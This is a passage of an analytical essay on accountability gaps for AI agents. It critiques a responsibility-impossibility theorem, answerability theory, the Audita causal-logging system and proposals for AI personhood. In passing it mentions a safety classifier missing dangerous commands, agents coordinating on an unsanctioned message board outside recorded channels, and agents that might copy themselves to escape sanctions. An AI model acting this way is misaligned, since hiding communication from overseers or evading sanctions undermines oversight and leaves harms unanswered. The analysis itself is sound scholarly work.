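Some philosophers think a culpability gap can be acceptable. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society tolerates this if the risk is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that reasonable care is much harder to define for AI than for bridges. For example, Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands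 in Anthropic's own experiment, and it is unclear whether a company that relies on the classifier has taken reasonable care.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the responsibility gap into a theorem. They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares, which can go to people or AI systems, and require the division to satisfy four axioms:

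1. *Attributability*: anyone with a share must have affected the probability of the outcome.
2. *Foreseeability Bound*: nobody's share may exceed the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew at the time.
3. *Non-Vacuity*: at least one share must reach some minimum size, so that responsibility isn't spread too thinly to matter.
4. *Completeness*: the shares must add up to 100%.

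The theorem also needs a measure of how unpredictable an AI system is. Its *executive autonomy* is the probability that it acts outside the range its human supervisor would approve. Its *epistemic autonomy* is the fraction of uncertainty about its beliefs that remains after someone learns the supervisor's beliefs. *Compound autonomy* is the product of the two. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that an AI system's behaviour mixes a policy that follows human wishes with a private policy of its own. Compound autonomy then measures the part of its behaviour that is both independent of human wishes and hidden from everyone else.

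Finally, the theorem applies only where there is a *mixed cycle*, a loop of influence that includes at least one person and one AI system. At the online shop, a coding agent, an AI approver and an engineer form a mixed cycle. The agent proposes a command, the approver rules on it, the engineer sees the result and gives new instructions, and the agent adapts to them.

The threshold, which Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon, is:

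Λ̂* = 1 − 1/|C_min|

Here C_min is the smallest mixed cycle in the system and |C_min| is the number of participants in it. Λ̂ (lambda) is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI system in a mixed cycle. According to the theorem, if Λ̂ is greater than Λ̂*, no division of responsibility can satisfy all four axioms for every outcome.

The proof is short:

- Some outcomes arise only from the interaction within the cycle. By Attributability, only its participants can have a share.
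- Each participant's ability to foresee such an outcome is at most 1 − Λ̂, because the outcome depends on AI behaviour that the participant can't predict. This limit applies to the AI systems too, since they can't predict how the others will respond to them.
- By the Foreseeability Bound, no share can exceed 1 − Λ̂, so the shares add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ̂).
- Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if |C_min| × (1 − Λ̂) is less than 1. This happens exactly when Λ̂ is above the threshold.

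Suppose the shop's coding agent has an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.8, so its compound autonomy is 0.72. The approver's is 0.76. The lower value, 0.72, is above the threshold for three participants, which is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Each participant can bear at most 1 − 0.72, or 28%, of the responsibility for a deletion that arises from the cycle. Together they can bear 84%, which leaves 16% that nobody can fairly take. The table shows how the total changes with the level of autonomy.

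| Lowest compound autonomy | Largest share each can bear | Total for three participants | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 150% | Nothing |
| 0.67 | 33% | 100% | Nothing |
| 0.72 | 28% | 84% | 16% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 30% | 70% |

A total above 100% means only that there are several ways to divide the responsibility.

In this example, two of the three shares belong to AI systems. If Porter and colleagues are right that an AI system can't be accountable, the engineer is accountable for 28% and no one is accountable for the other 72%. With a single person in the cycle, any compound autonomy above zero would leave some responsibility for which no one is accountable.

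The theorem doesn't apply to one-way arrangements, in which people review an AI system's output but the system doesn't adapt to their response. MASAI was one-way because the program that scored the mammograms never adapted to the radiologists' decisions.

### Problems with the proof

The weakest step is the claim that nobody's foresight can exceed 1 − Λ̂. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that a participant has little information about the AI systems' private beliefs, and wrongly infer that she can't give the outcome a high probability. If the shop's cycle ended in a wrong deletion on 95 nights out of 100, the engineer could predict the next one with 95% confidence from experience alone. One formula in their appendix accounts for how common an outcome is, but the final bound omits it.

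Rare harms cause the opposite problem. A drunk driver may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone on a particular trip. If she kills someone, the Foreseeability Bound limits her share of the responsibility to 0.1%, and there may be no one to assign the other 99.9% to, even though no AI was involved. A court would normally ask whether she could have recognised the risk, without limiting her responsibility to its probability.

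Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that a satisfactory division always exists below the threshold. To prove this, they assume that the participants' foresight probabilities add up to at least 1, which is usually false for rare harms. The threshold therefore does not separate cases in which responsibility can be assigned from those in which it cannot.

The proof also excludes everyone outside the cycle. The manager deployed the shop's agents, chose their permissions and could have switched them off. She takes no part in the nightly exchange of commands, but her decisions affected the probability of a deletion, and attributability would allow her a share of the responsibility. A worse design can also score higher in the model. If the shop extended the cycle to a fourth participant who understood no more than the others, the maximum total would rise from 84% to 112%. Adding people to a process doesn't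 usually make it clearer who is responsible, and diffusion of responsibility can lead each of them to do less.

According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, audits and transparency can't close the gap while autonomy stays the same. But they accept that transparency can lower epistemic autonomy. If better records reduced the coding agent's epistemic autonomy from 0.8 to 0.7, its compound autonomy would fall to 0.63 and the maximum total would rise to 111%. So even in their model, an organisation may be able to avoid the gap by making its agents easier to understand, without reducing their freedom to act.

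The simulations don't answer these objections. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random collectives of five people and five AI systems, and found unassigned responsibility in every case to which the theorem applied and in no others. But they calculated the unassigned share with the formula from the proof, which is positive exactly when autonomy exceeds the threshold, so no other result was possible. They say that the experiments check only the model's internal consistency. The simulations can reveal a programming error, but they can't show that the axioms are reasonable or that real systems have the assumed levels of autonomy. Nobody has yet measured these levels in a working system. One of the paper's worked examples uses an invented figure, 0.621, which places a group of trading agents just below the threshold.

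### Laws that reject the axioms

Even if the proof were sound, one of its axioms, the Foreseeability Bound, conflicts with how the law often assigns liability. Strict liability can apply to a defect that the manufacturer could not have foreseen. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer could not have foreseen it.

Under joint and several liability, one party's share of responsibility does not reduce another's liability. If the shop, the agent's supplier and the approver's supplier together caused a loss of $1 million, each would be liable to the customers for 100% of it, although the customers could collect the money only once. A company that paid the full amount could then seek contributions from the other two. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine in support of Completeness, but it works without fixed shares. They also mention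 it as a precedent for the collective forms of accountability they think highly autonomous systems will need.

These doctrines determine who pays, but there may still be nobody who deserves blame. A company that pays under strict liability may have done nothing wrong, so the culpability gap remains.

The theorem is more useful for seeing which demands conflict. An organisation that wants very unpredictable agents can't also insist both that nobody answers for more than they could foresee and that individual shares of responsibility cover the whole harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can belong to the group as a whole, as in some African and Confucian traditions.

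Another formal result supports concentrating power in one participant. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, when everyone has perfect information, a group's procedure always leaves some individual responsible if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". There, the group's choices select one participant, who then decides among all the options. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) finds that a procedure must have this form to rule out diffusion of responsibility. An owner who can only accept or reject what a triage model passes on doesn't decide among all the options, and she doesn't have perfect information either. Giving her the final decision is therefore not enough to guarantee that responsibility is fairly hers.

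### Owing an answer without having foreseen the harm

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, think that someone can owe an explanation for a harm she neither caused through carelessness nor foresaw. They call this *strict moral answerability*. Their example is the head of a research group who has an AI agent handle her correspondence. It processes dozens of messages an hour, so she can't approve each one, but she can decide beforehand what the agent may do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her. She can then review its work and revise her instructions.

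If an AI agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, the user whose role includes protecting confidential work has to answer for it. She may be able to justify what happened, or to excuse it by showing that she could not reasonably have known about a flaw in her instructions. Blame is appropriate only if she can do neither.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this kind of view. He argues that a person can answer for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, which she did not have if the harm was unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against harms of that type. Their reply is convincing for a leaked manuscript, since anyone who lets an agent send email can imagine a leak. It is less convincing if the type of harm was new, because she could not have taken precautions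 against something nobody had thought of. The person therefore needs to foresee the type of harm, but not the particular event.

Baum and colleagues also reject the assumption behind Completeness. "Responsibility is not a pie", they write, so one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. If the shop's agent deletes active accounts, the shop can owe its customers a full explanation of why it gave the agent that power, and the supplier can owe a full explanation of why the agent misread its instructions. Compensation is different because the customers' losses are a fixed sum that someone has to pay. Baum and colleagues leave open who that should be.

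Their theory covers one person who supervises one or more agents. It leaves out agents that negotiate with one another, several people who share oversight, and principals that are institutions, so it would need to be extended before it could settle what OpenAI owed for the attack on Hugging Face. Baum and colleagues also warn that written instructions and regular reviews can become theatre that satisfies a regulator but changes nothing. Strict answerability would at least prevent an owner from ending the discussion by saying she followed the procedure. However, an owner who explains herself but faces no possible consequence is not accountable in Bovens's sense.

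### Records for tracing causes

An owner can give a useful answer only if she can find out what happened. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that records every command sent among a group of AI agents, robots and people. Each sender signs its message and lists the earlier messages it acted on, and the system regularly seals the record so that anyone can detect later changes.

After a harm, Audita discards commands whose effects never contributed to it. It then reruns the incident with particular commands changed, to see whether the harm would still have happened. Each cause receives a degree of responsibility:

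ρ = 1 / (|X*| + |W*|)

X* is a smallest set of actions that must change together to prevent the harm, and W* is a set of other events that the test holds fixed as they actually happened. The vertical bars mean the number of items in each set. If the shop's deletion needed both the agent's command and the approver's consent, changing either one would have prevented it, so each has a degree of 1, for a total of 2. If two agents had each sent a command that was enough on its own to delete the accounts, both commands would have to change, so each agent would have a degree of 1/2. Du and Chen say that the degrees need not add up to one.

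Audita treats an agent as culpable only if the agent was a cause and also breached a duty. An omission, such as a supervisor's failure to send a required order to stop, can also count as a cause.

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models that solved school mathematics problems. In at least 95% of the failures, the agent that made the mistake shared responsibility with the agent that should have caught it when combining the answers, so a method that names one culprit misses part of the responsibility. The average error in assigning responsibility was 0.589 for a language model that read the logs and picked a culprit, and 0.159 for the version of Audita that doesn't need to know the correct answers. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, Audita never named one, while language models named one every time, although they could have answered "none". An organisation that has an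 AI system investigate its accidents should therefore not treat a named culprit as evidence that there was one.

Audita's verdicts depend on the duties that the organisation has registered. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. Audita could have treated the lack of a stop order after OpenAI's alert of 27 June as an omission only if somebody had a registered duty to give one. Audita can apply registered duties consistently, but people have to decide which duties to register.

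The method also needs records that are hard to get. Exact reruns require fixed model versions and settings, which a company often can't get from a commercial model run on its supplier's servers. The records also omit messages sent outside the recorded channel, such as those on the unsanctioned message board that OpenAI's agents used to coordinate. The evidence for the method comes from software tests and simulated robots. Du and Chen present the verdicts as information for courts and insurers, who would still have to decide on liability.

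### Making the AI system answer for itself

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) suggest that the law could hold some AI systems directly responsible. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI system could have a duty to pay for damage without having the right to vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

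Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can seize the ship itself and sell it to pay the claims. An AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its owner dies. If it then caused harm, there might be no person or company to sue. They think this could also happen with useful systems, including ones that supervise other AI systems.

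A simpler rule would require every AI system to have a human or corporate owner. Leibo and colleagues object that owners can disappear, and that those who remain may escape liability by arguing that they could not foresee what their AI would do. Strict liability would answer the second objection, so their case is strongest for systems without an owner.

One proposal is a deposit or insurance to cover the harm an agent may do. The idea comes from Roman law, under which a master could give a slave a fund to trade with and was liable only up to the fund's value. If the same limit applied today and an agent with a $500,000 deposit caused a $2 million loss, the victims would recover only $500,000. A company that had profited from the agent would avoid the other $1.5 million unless the law also held it liable.

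The most serious objection is that a sanction deters only if it matters to whoever bears it. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument that AI systems without property have nothing to lose, and that giving them property rights would make it possible to deter them. But an agent can own money without changing its behaviour to keep it. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same tasks with and without a deposit at risk. Even an agent that did respond might escape by copying itself under a new identity, much as some companies close to avoid their debts and reopen under another name. Leibo and colleagues describe two possible ways to prevent this. Each agent could have a permanent identity with money tied to it, or agents could be allowed to do business only in recognised roles within a monitored network, so that a copy without such a role could not legally operate.

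Some sanctions would work even if the AI system were indifferent to them. A court could use the deposit to compensate victims and order the system shut down to prevent further harm. But these measures would give its developers little reason to build the next system more carefully unless the developers also lost something.
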